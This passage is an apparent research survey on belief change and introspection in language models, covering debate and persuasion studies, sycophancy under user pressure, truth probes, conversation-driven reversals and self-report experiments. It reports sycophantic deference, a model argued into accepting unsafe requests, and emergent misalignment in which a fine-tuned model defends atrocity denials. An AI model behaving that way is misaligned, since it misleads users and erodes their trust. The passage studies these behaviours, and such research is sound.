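Geng and colleagues conclude that changes in behaviour broadly follow changes in stated views. The results in the table give some reason to doubt this. GPT-5's stated views changed eight times as often after reading as after its own research, but its behaviour changed equally often. The behaviour of Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 also changed by nearly the same amount in both experiments. Those figures could largely reflect how often a model picks a different tool even without reading or research. None of the experiments included a neutral activity for comparison, like the group that read no corrections in the research on backfire effects.

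Attempts to persuade provide stronger evidence. When one model tried to persuade another over two to ten rounds, the other's stated views changed early, while its behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Random variation in tool choice would not explain this pattern, because it would not increase with each round.

The debates may also exaggerate how easily models change their views in normal use. The researchers picked unsafe requests that one model accepted and the other refused. They also instructed each model to argue for a side, and those instructions were still in its context window when the researchers asked again.

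It is not clear what in the reading changed Grok 4's answers. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each political topic. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading the rest of the conservative texts, and it changed just as many after reading only those 200 sentences. The relevant passages and the general tone of the rest each seem to have been enough on their own.

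These changes last only within the conversation, so GPT-5 would have gone back to its original way of answering in a new conversation after the debate. If a person returns to an old opinion weeks after an argument, we have some reason to think the opinion was firm. We can't infer this when a language model returns to an earlier answer in a new conversation, because even its most casual answers come back with the same probabilities as before.

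### How users express a false belief

A single sentence from a user can change a model's view, and its effect depends partly on the phrasing. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "London is the capital of France", and expressed every falsehood in 19 ways. For this example, they then asked separately whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. A model counted as following the user only if it answered yes to London and no to Paris. They started with 18 open models and left out two that knew too few of the facts.

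Talking to the model as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") was among the most persuasive approaches. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", formal language and appeals to authority also worked well. Models were less likely to follow a falsehood that the user phrased as a question, hedged with "might", or attributed to someone else, as in "My brother believes the capital of France is London."

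Some of these differences are sensible, since a brother's belief is weaker evidence about the capital of France than a reference book. But "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive phrasings, and a person who answered yes after hearing it would only be going along with the supposition. A model's yes after such a sentence does not necessarily reflect a changed belief.

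Larger models generally followed falsehoods less often than smaller ones in the Llama and Gemma families, though not clearly in the Qwen family. Instruction-tuned models also tended to follow falsehoods less often than versions without that training, but there were exceptions.

Appeals to authority don't always have the strongest effect. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text, and found that simply stating the wrong answer led them to adopt it 58% of the time, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority. The models and the exact phrasings were different, so it is hard to say which explains the disagreement.

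### Learning from evidence and yielding to pressure

A model that changes its answer may be learning something, or it may be giving way to a user who has offered no good reason, which researchers call sycophancy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) separates two requirements for a model's answers. They should stay the same under added pressure if the evidence has not changed, and they should change when the evidence does. A model that ignores everything its users say meets only the first requirement.

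Researchers can test whether a model resists pressure and whether it responds to evidence by varying what follows its first answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), the user sometimes suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In other conversations, the model receives a reference note containing real evidence, or the user offers the same information as a personal opinion. The researchers count how often pressure turns a right answer into a wrong one, and how often evidence turns a wrong answer into a right one. *BeliefShift* (2026) includes a similar test for longer conversations.

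Changing to a wrong answer can be reasonable if the evidence is misleading. Suppose a model gives one option out of ten an 80% chance of being right and another option 5%. A source that is right 90% of the time then picks the second option. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the second option from 5% to 81%, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the second option rises to 32% and the first falls to 57%, so the model should keep its answer.

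In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four more recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, and the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed a false claim much more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record on earlier questions. When a user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

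But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

People sometimes back down only to keep the peace, and a model might likewise agree with a user without changing the answer it would give elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models that either the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. Both prompts said that only factual correctness would count. The user's false belief had about the same effect either way, and a separate check confirmed that the models could use the information about who was reading. This makes it less likely that they were agreeing for the user's benefit, though training could still have left them with a habit of agreeing even when the user can't see the answer.

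Comparing the two Claude models shows why resistance to a user is hard to interpret. Half the questions in this test were ones the model had first got wrong, and the claim supported the correct answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the claim 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a credible source. Opus 5 did so only 21% and 27% of the time.

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most of the good evidence. Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to follow credible sources, and the drops in deference to users and to credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 across the four models. If Opus 5 stands by its answer when a user challenges it, the user therefore learns little about how well founded the answer is, because the model would probably have stood by it even if a textbook had contradicted it.

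## Evidence from inside language models

The tests described so far compare what a model writes under different conditions. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. If those numbers separated true claims from false ones however the question was asked, that would be good evidence of something stable behind the model's variable answers.

### How a probe works

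The list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer, usually several thousand long, is known as a hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier trained on such lists. To build one for truth, researchers give the model many true and false statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and copy the hidden state at the last token of each. If that list is *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, a linear probe calculates

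score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*.

A fitting procedure chooses *b* and the probe's weights *w* so that true statements score high and false ones low. The model's own weights stay the same. Researchers then test the probe on new statements, usually by calculating its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

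An encouraging early result came in 2023, when Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that models encode a "geometry of truth" that is consistent across tasks. If so, a researcher could word a claim in any way and see how the model represents it, without relying on an answer that may depend on the prompt's layout, random sampling or a habit of agreeing with the user.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this hope on ten models. The researchers took true and false statements and added typos, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them in the style of Yoda from Star Wars ("Much to learn, you still have"). For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but it generally fell as the text became more unusual. The researchers trained a new probe for each altered version, so the drop can't be the result of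 using a probe trained on the original wording. A badly misspelled sentence may simply be hard to read, but translation also caused large losses, even though the translated sentences were no less predictable to the model.

Results for milder rewording conflict. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 for reworded answers to new questions, but the rewording only added openings such as "Simply put". *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) studied models trained to give wrong answers, and its probe's nearly perfect score fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were paraphrased.

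A probe's performance also depends on its training examples. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statements worked on the other four, but probes trained on sycophantic answers did not. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well across them. A probe can therefore fail on new material even when the model represents truth there in a form that a probe could read.

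### Answers a model can recognise but not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models know more facts than their answers reveal. For each question they collected plausible answers, some correct and some not, and gave every answer a score. They defined the model's knowledge, *K*, as

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

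An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than any external score.

The researchers used three external scores: the probability that the model would write the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would judge the answer correct if shown it. Their internal score came from a linear probe, which they trained on 2,000 questions the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one. They kept those facts out of the test.

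One test question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows three of the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
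| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full study covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 1,700 questions on who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label represented a musician. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not come up. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question. Its *K* was 40% higher on average (0.7 instead of 0.5, for example), with a gap of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

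On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. On about one in six of these (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. On the rest, the probe did not find full knowledge either. An answer missing from 1,000 draws is improbable but not impossible, since an answer with a one in 1,000 chance on each draw will fail to appear 37% of the time.

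Repeating a question can therefore miss an answer the model could recognise. Showing the model possible answers and asking whether each is correct helps, and this was the best of the three external scores throughout. Rewording the question might also help, but Gekhman and colleagues tested only one wording of each question because the experiment already required a lot of resources, even though the definition of *K* covers every paraphrase.

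In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of context in larger models, using only the models' answers. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25–33%. For example, a model may know where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly.

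However, a fact counted as encoded if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. Suppose a model fails each task or question independently 10% of the time. It will appear to have encoded 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and to be unable to recall 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of them. Many of the "lost" facts may be ones that the model gets right on three of the four questions.

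### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe may combine pieces of information that the model never combines when it answers. For comparison, a probe with all its weights set to 1 would give the right total for a shopping receipt with the total torn off, even if nobody in the shop had added up the prices. A probe's success therefore shows that someone can extract the answer from the hidden states, but not that the answer influences what the model writes.

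This objection limits what *Inside-Out* shows but does not explain away its results. The probe could not have learned who makes the B58 from its training questions, so the relevant information must have come from the model. But the probe might have detected something simpler than the fact itself. The correct answers came from a database and the wrong ones from the model, which may have made up some of the names. A probe that favoured real people and companies would then do better than chance. Using correct answers to other questions as the wrong candidates would be a stricter test.

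In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used a similar safeguard in a task about paths on a grid, by making every false endpoint the true endpoint of another path. On the longer paths, their probe found almost nothing in a small model, so probes do not always find hidden knowledge.

In their main experiment, the same model judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. The model's output score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no", but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions, and it separated them from invalid ones nearly as well as the probe did, with an AUC of 0.89. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked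 examples had about the same effect.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. The conclusion is convincing for their task, but less so for *Inside-Out*. A general bias towards yes raises the scores of all answers to a question without changing their order, and *K* depends only on the order. Gekhman and colleagues had also compared their probe with output probabilities.

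### Representations that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a probe's scores from one exchange to the next, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and trained the probe on the hidden state at the answer word.

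When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and included a few reversed answers, the first probe began to score wrong answers as factual. It had apparently learned to detect the expected answer instead of the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe that also had to classify answers correctly with the opposite-day prompt.

To measure change, they subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's score for each question, then added up the differences to get a margin. If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1, that question contributes 3. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it contributes −2. A negative margin means that, overall, the hidden states now represent wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

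The researchers then replayed two ready-made conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for questions about each conversation's topic went from positive to negative, so answers the model had represented as factual at the start now counted as non-factual, and vice versa. The margin for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same.

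The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The chakra conversation is the clearer case because people disagree about the correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness. The reversal was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

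Lampinen and colleagues also steered the model by pushing its hidden states, just before it answered, in a direction that normally makes "yes" more likely. On the chakra questions, the push made "yes" more likely in an empty conversation but less likely after the chakra conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it still had its usual effect. This direction came from a different point in the text than the one used for the factuality probe, so the experiment does not show whether the model uses what that probe measures.

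### A change of belief or a change of role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the model was playing a role. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth each time the speaker changed, which is more often than people usually change their beliefs. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect, so reading strange claims was not enough to shift the margin much.

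A reversed score also does not prove that the model has stopped representing the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe trained only on cases where the true answer is also the expected one may be tracking either. Training on opposite day reduces this problem, but the probe could still track what is expected, rather than what is true, in some other kind of role.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They tested it on falsehoods the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves." On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training the model to answer in character raised the scores of these falsehoods by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended them only 14% of the time. When the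 model was prompted to play the character, these falsehoods also still scored as false, although their scores fell less than those of falsehoods the character would have rejected.

Another kind of training had a deeper effect. Training a model on bad medical advice can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In a Llama model trained to be misaligned, falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale. The model defended false statements 56% of the time. When answering related questions, it reasoned from them in 82% of cases, compared with 34.5% for the historical characters.

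Playing Darwin changed little, while a conversation about chakras reversed the scores. One possible explanation is that a prompt naming a character makes the pretence obvious, as a story does, while the replayed conversations presented the claims as the assistant's own. Neither study tested this, and they used different models.

As in the debates run by Geng and colleagues, any change of belief would not carry over to a new conversation. Whether to call it a belief depends partly on how far it spreads. If the model went on to recommend chakra healing instead of medicine when asked to plan a patient's care, it would be harder to dismiss the change as playing a role. The model's answers about general facts stayed stable, which suggests that the effect was fairly narrow.

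### Testing a belief against other beliefs

Two of a model's beliefs may have equal support but differ in how well they fit with everything else the model accepts. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden.

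To measure this, they first used a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither. The last group was for statements about invented things, such as "Dostab is a scencer." A statement *P* that the probe labelled true counted as a belief. They paired it with every other statement *x* that the probe had labelled true or neither, gave the model the sentence "Given *x*, *P*", and used a second probe to estimate the probability that this sentence was true. The stability of the belief is

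*γ*(*P*) = number of *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t* ÷ total number of *x*,

where *t* is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that counted as beliefs. A belief that stays above *t* with 176 out of 200 other statements has a stability of 0.88.

Across 12 models, the median average stability score was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for what medicines treat. How strongly a model held a belief explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually fragile in different models.

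The scores partly reflect doubts about *x*, even when *x* is unrelated to *P*. The second probe was trained on labels that count "Given *x*, *P*" as neither true nor false whenever *x* is false. Suppose *P* has a 95% probability of being true and an unrelated *x* has a 40% probability of being false. The conditional probability of *P* given *x* is still 95%, but a score that follows these labels falls to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Another method in the same paper leaves out the "neither" cases, and its scores were much closer to 1. So a score of 0.71 does not mean that 29% of the other statements lowered the model's confidence in what a medicine treats.

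Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability predicts resistance to challenge. It did, but only weakly. They matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability scores, and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. Support for the less stable belief moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and it could be distinguished from zero in only 11 of the 36. The measure also counts increases in support as movement.

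### Stored facts and calculated answers

Internal evidence may also help separate stored answers from calculated ones. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes trained on a different model's hidden states often did just as well, which suggests that the probes were mostly detecting question difficulty. Models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so one model's hidden states predicted another's success well.

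The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now gave a small but consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on mathematics. This makes sense if success on a factual question depends on whether that particular model stored the fact, while a calculation is about equally hard for any model of similar ability.

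Repeating a question can't provide this kind of evidence, because stored and calculated answers can be equally consistent. It also can't reveal a correct answer that the model recognises but almost never writes. But hidden states, like answers, depend on the conversation so far. A researcher who probed Gemma only at the end of the chakra conversation would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one who probed it at the start. Evidence that a model has stored a fact is therefore stronger when the probe gives the same result in several unrelated conversations and the model can also use the fact in its answers.

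## Self-reports by people and language models

A self-report is a statement by a person or system about its own states, reasons, preferences or knowledge. It is often much harder to check than a claim about a public fact. If a model names the wrong manufacturer for a bus, anyone can look up the right one, but if a man says he bought a coat for its lining, there may be no record of his real reason anywhere, including in his own memory.

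Asking about a state may also create it. A woman engrossed in a novel may not be happy or unhappy in any way she could name until a friend asks, and thinking about it may change her mood. Researchers try to avoid both difficulties by producing the state or its cause themselves, so that they know what a correct report would be.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. Someone who immediately recalls their mother's maiden name can usually say only that it "just came" to them. People explain their choices much more fluently, but Nisbett and Wilson thought these explanations come from general theories about what makes people like things.

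In one experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

The stockings were identical, so no pair can have had a better knit. But, as in the experiment on broken glass, a difference across the group doesn't show which people were affected. About a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen the right-most pair even if position had no effect, so some of those who denied that position had affected them may have been right.

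*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite this experiment are wrong about what introspection should reveal. The last pair may really have looked better to the shoppers, in which case they correctly reported how it looked and were wrong only about why. It takes an experiment to find out what made it look better.

Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated how intelligent, flexible and sympathetic to clients she was, and how much they liked her, then said how each detail had affected each judgement. People who had not read the file estimated how such details would affect their own judgements.

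On intelligence, the women's reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. On the other three judgements, the women's reports were almost useless, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.14. Their reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses on all four. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

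That is a good test, but this experiment applied it weakly. Each correlation compares group averages for only five details, and averaging would have hidden a woman's knowledge of her own unusual reasons. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the women did have some access to their reasons.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a wrong explanation. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

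People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. Many gave reasons for the choice they had not made. Some mentioned a feature that only the face in their hand had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so that feature can't have been the reason for their choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice. The researchers call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

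Independent raters found that explanations of swapped and genuine choices were equally confident, detailed and emotional, so a listener can't rely on confidence or detail to tell the two apart. This doesn't show that people also made up their reasons for the genuine choices. They might have remembered those reasons and improvised only after a swap.

The effect extends to opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so that someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. When they discussed their answers, 69% of people accepted at least one reversal. People noticed reversals of strong opinions more often, but they still missed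 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale.

Critics reply that people may notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a computer, once with colour photographs and once with black-and-white faces. They made eight swaps per person and later asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* also counted swaps that people pointed out only later.

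| What the researchers swapped | Noticed at the time | Noticed at the time or identified later |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, by sleight of hand | 13% | At most 26% |
| Moral opinions on a questionnaire | 41% | Just under half |
| Identification decisions | 19% | 61% |
| Faces, on a computer | 60% | 72% |
| Colour photographs, on a computer | 56% | 92% |

With the colour photographs, people later identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for the picture on the screen.

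The reply is much weaker for faces, which are closer to the original experiment. People later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked out about 9% of the unswapped pairs. If they guessed at that rate whenever they didn't remember, they remembered only about 23% of the unmentioned swaps. Some may also have missed a swap at the time and worked it out later from the sheet, because they would never have chosen the picture they saw.

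Grassi and colleagues found that people's pupils widened more at swapped pictures than at others, even when they said nothing about the swap. They may have noticed it, or their bodies may have reacted to something they had not consciously registered. The distinction makes little practical difference to an interviewer, because someone who knowingly explains a choice they never made, to be polite or to get on with the task, is as misleading as someone who was fooled.

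### When people can describe their own thinking

Nisbett and Wilson are less skeptical of reports of current experience. They accept that people know what they are feeling, paying attention to and intending to do. They also acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about their own reasons.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended the method of asking people to think aloud while they work, so that they report what they are attending to instead of explaining it later. Someone multiplying 24 by 7 might say "a hundred and forty, twenty-eight, a hundred and sixty-eight". The first two numbers are 20 × 7 and 4 × 7, and an observer can check that they add up to the third.

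Later experiments found that thinking aloud changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between gambles. When people instead described their thinking after finishing a task, they forgot or made up a substantial amount.

People can also sometimes report their reasons accurately. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared how much weight people said they gave to each feature of the options with the weights that best explained their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified their whole method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Because the researchers estimated the weights separately for each person, these results are better evidence about individuals than the group averages in the job applicant experiment.

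People probably report more accurately on features they deliberately compared than on influences they had no reason to suspect. A shopper choosing stockings may know that price mattered more than colour without realising that the stockings' position also mattered.

### What would count as introspection in a language model

Language models have read an enormous amount of human self-description, so they can produce a convincing report about a mood or a motive whether or not anything corresponds to it. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, adopt four criteria for an introspective report from the researcher Jack Lindsey:

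- The report is accurate.
- The state it describes causes the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The model does not infer the state from text it can read, including its own earlier output.
- The model registers the state in some way before reporting it, so that the state does not simply push the matching word into the answer.

The third criterion rules out cases where a model writes three cheerful paragraphs, reads them back, and calls itself cheerful. To see why the fourth is needed, suppose researchers add the pattern for "volcano" to a model's hidden states, which makes it more likely to write "volcano" whatever the topic. If they ask what it is thinking about and it answers "volcanoes", the answer is accurate and the added pattern caused it, but the model need not have noticed anything.

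### Rating happiness from 0 to 9

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested a very simple kind of self-report. Eight open models each had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, the researchers asked the model to rate separately, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was. They removed each question and answer before the conversation continued. They also trained a probe for each state.

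They did not use the single digit that the model happened to write. If Pr(*d*) is the probability the model gives to the digit *d*, they calculated

rating = 0 × Pr(0) + 1 × Pr(1) + … + 9 × Pr(9).

A model that gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% therefore has a rating of 7.4.

The researchers then pushed the models' hidden states along the direction the probe measured. The rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The average difference between pushing down and pushing up was 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. This is good evidence that these internal states can affect the ratings.

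Without steering, however, the rating was a poor guide to the state before the question. Even in the combinations with a clear positive link, the probe's score over the previous reply explained only 2.0% of the variation in the rating on average. During the conversations, the ratings for happiness, interest and focus tended to rise while the probe scores fell.

The link was stronger when the researchers read the probe after the question, just before the model answered. It then explained 13.6% of the variation in the combinations with a clear link. But the question had shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score after the user's real next message.

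A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores just as much, so asking about happiness probably had no special effect on the model's mood. Both questions asked for a single digit, and preparing to write a digit instead of an ordinary reply may be enough to change the hidden states. Either way, the rating mostly reflected the state after the question, but the researchers wanted to know about the state before it.

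The ratings also often tracked the wrong state. A rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only nine of the 32 combinations. Picking one of the four probes at random would be right in eight on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the happiness probe.

Larger models did no better at reporting the right state, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters, and none could reason before answering. The probes may also measure the tone of the writing more than any mood behind it, because their training data were replies that the models wrote when told to act, for example, happy or sad.

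### Noticing an altered state

A more direct test is to alter a model's hidden states and see whether it detects the change. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Lindsey found that large models sometimes reported that something unusual had happened, and occasionally named the concept he had added. In 100 trials without a change, the production models he tested never reported one. Other work found that models detect a change much more reliably than they identify it, and that altering the hidden states can make a model more likely to answer yes to any question.

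*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) explains that asking where the change occurred reduces this problem, because a general tendency to say yes doesn't help a model choose between several places. Zou and colleagues tested three models this way. They gave each model a text with ten labelled words or word pieces, and either added a concept to the hidden state at one of them or changed nothing. The text was the same in both cases. The model had to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own writing as a clue.

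They tried digits, letters and number words as labels, each in order and shuffled. The table gives the average over these six versions, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model | Correct position after a change | Correct "none" without a change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% (44–65%) | 89% (73–97%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% (27–72%) | 63% (13–97%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% (39–84%) | 88% (50–100%) |

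Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so all three models could often locate the change. Neither adding random patterns of the same size nor putting the concept's name in the text produced this result. But the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with concepts chosen at random.

When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama reported a change in 87% of the trials in which there was none, compared with only 3% when they were letters in order. A person whose reports of noise in a silent room depended on how the answer sheet was numbered would not be a reliable witness, even if they often pointed in the right direction when there was a noise.

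Zou and colleagues also traced how the models produced their reports. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier positions in the text. One small group of heads affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select which position it reported. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal output, the models were more likely to answer "none", even if the later heads still carried information about the position. A model that answers "none" may therefore still contain the information needed for a correct report.

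*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers put a model into what they call a pain state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could still detect it where the model formed its answer. But however they asked, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. This doesn't show that the model felt pain, but it does show that a model's failure to report a state is weak evidence that the state is absent.

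These experiments all use states that researchers imposed. Noticing a sudden disturbance is different from knowing one's usual preferences. For example, someone can feel a tap on the shoulder without knowing why they like one friend more than another.

### Learning to describe a hidden preference

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, gave a model preferences that it could not have guessed. They invented 100 characters, each with random likes and dislikes, and trained the model to choose as each character would. One was Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each option had five features, and its value to the character was

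*U* = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅,

where each *x* is a feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and each *p* is the weight the character gives it, from −100 to 100.

Suppose Gregor gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −40, and two machines are otherwise alike. A machine at 0.3 for noise and 0.8 for price scores −30 − 32 = −62. One at 0.6 and 0.2 scores −60 − 8 = −68, so he prefers the first, which is quieter but more expensive. The model's training data contained only the options and the correct choices, not the weights.

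In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature, then compared its reports with the weights that best explained its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices matched the characters' preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

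This passes a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. The weights were random, so an outsider with a good general theory of washing machines would have done no better than chance. The model also couldn't infer the answer from its earlier choices, because they were in other conversations.

In the main comparison of Qwen3 models, all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to describe its new preferences accurately. Two of the smaller models gave reports that somewhat contradicted their own choices. When the researchers trained only the earlier layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the information is available early enough for the parts that produce the description to use it.

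The researchers then looked inside the models for a sign of accurate reporting. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the same new character. Both models chose well, but only one described its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning no similarity.

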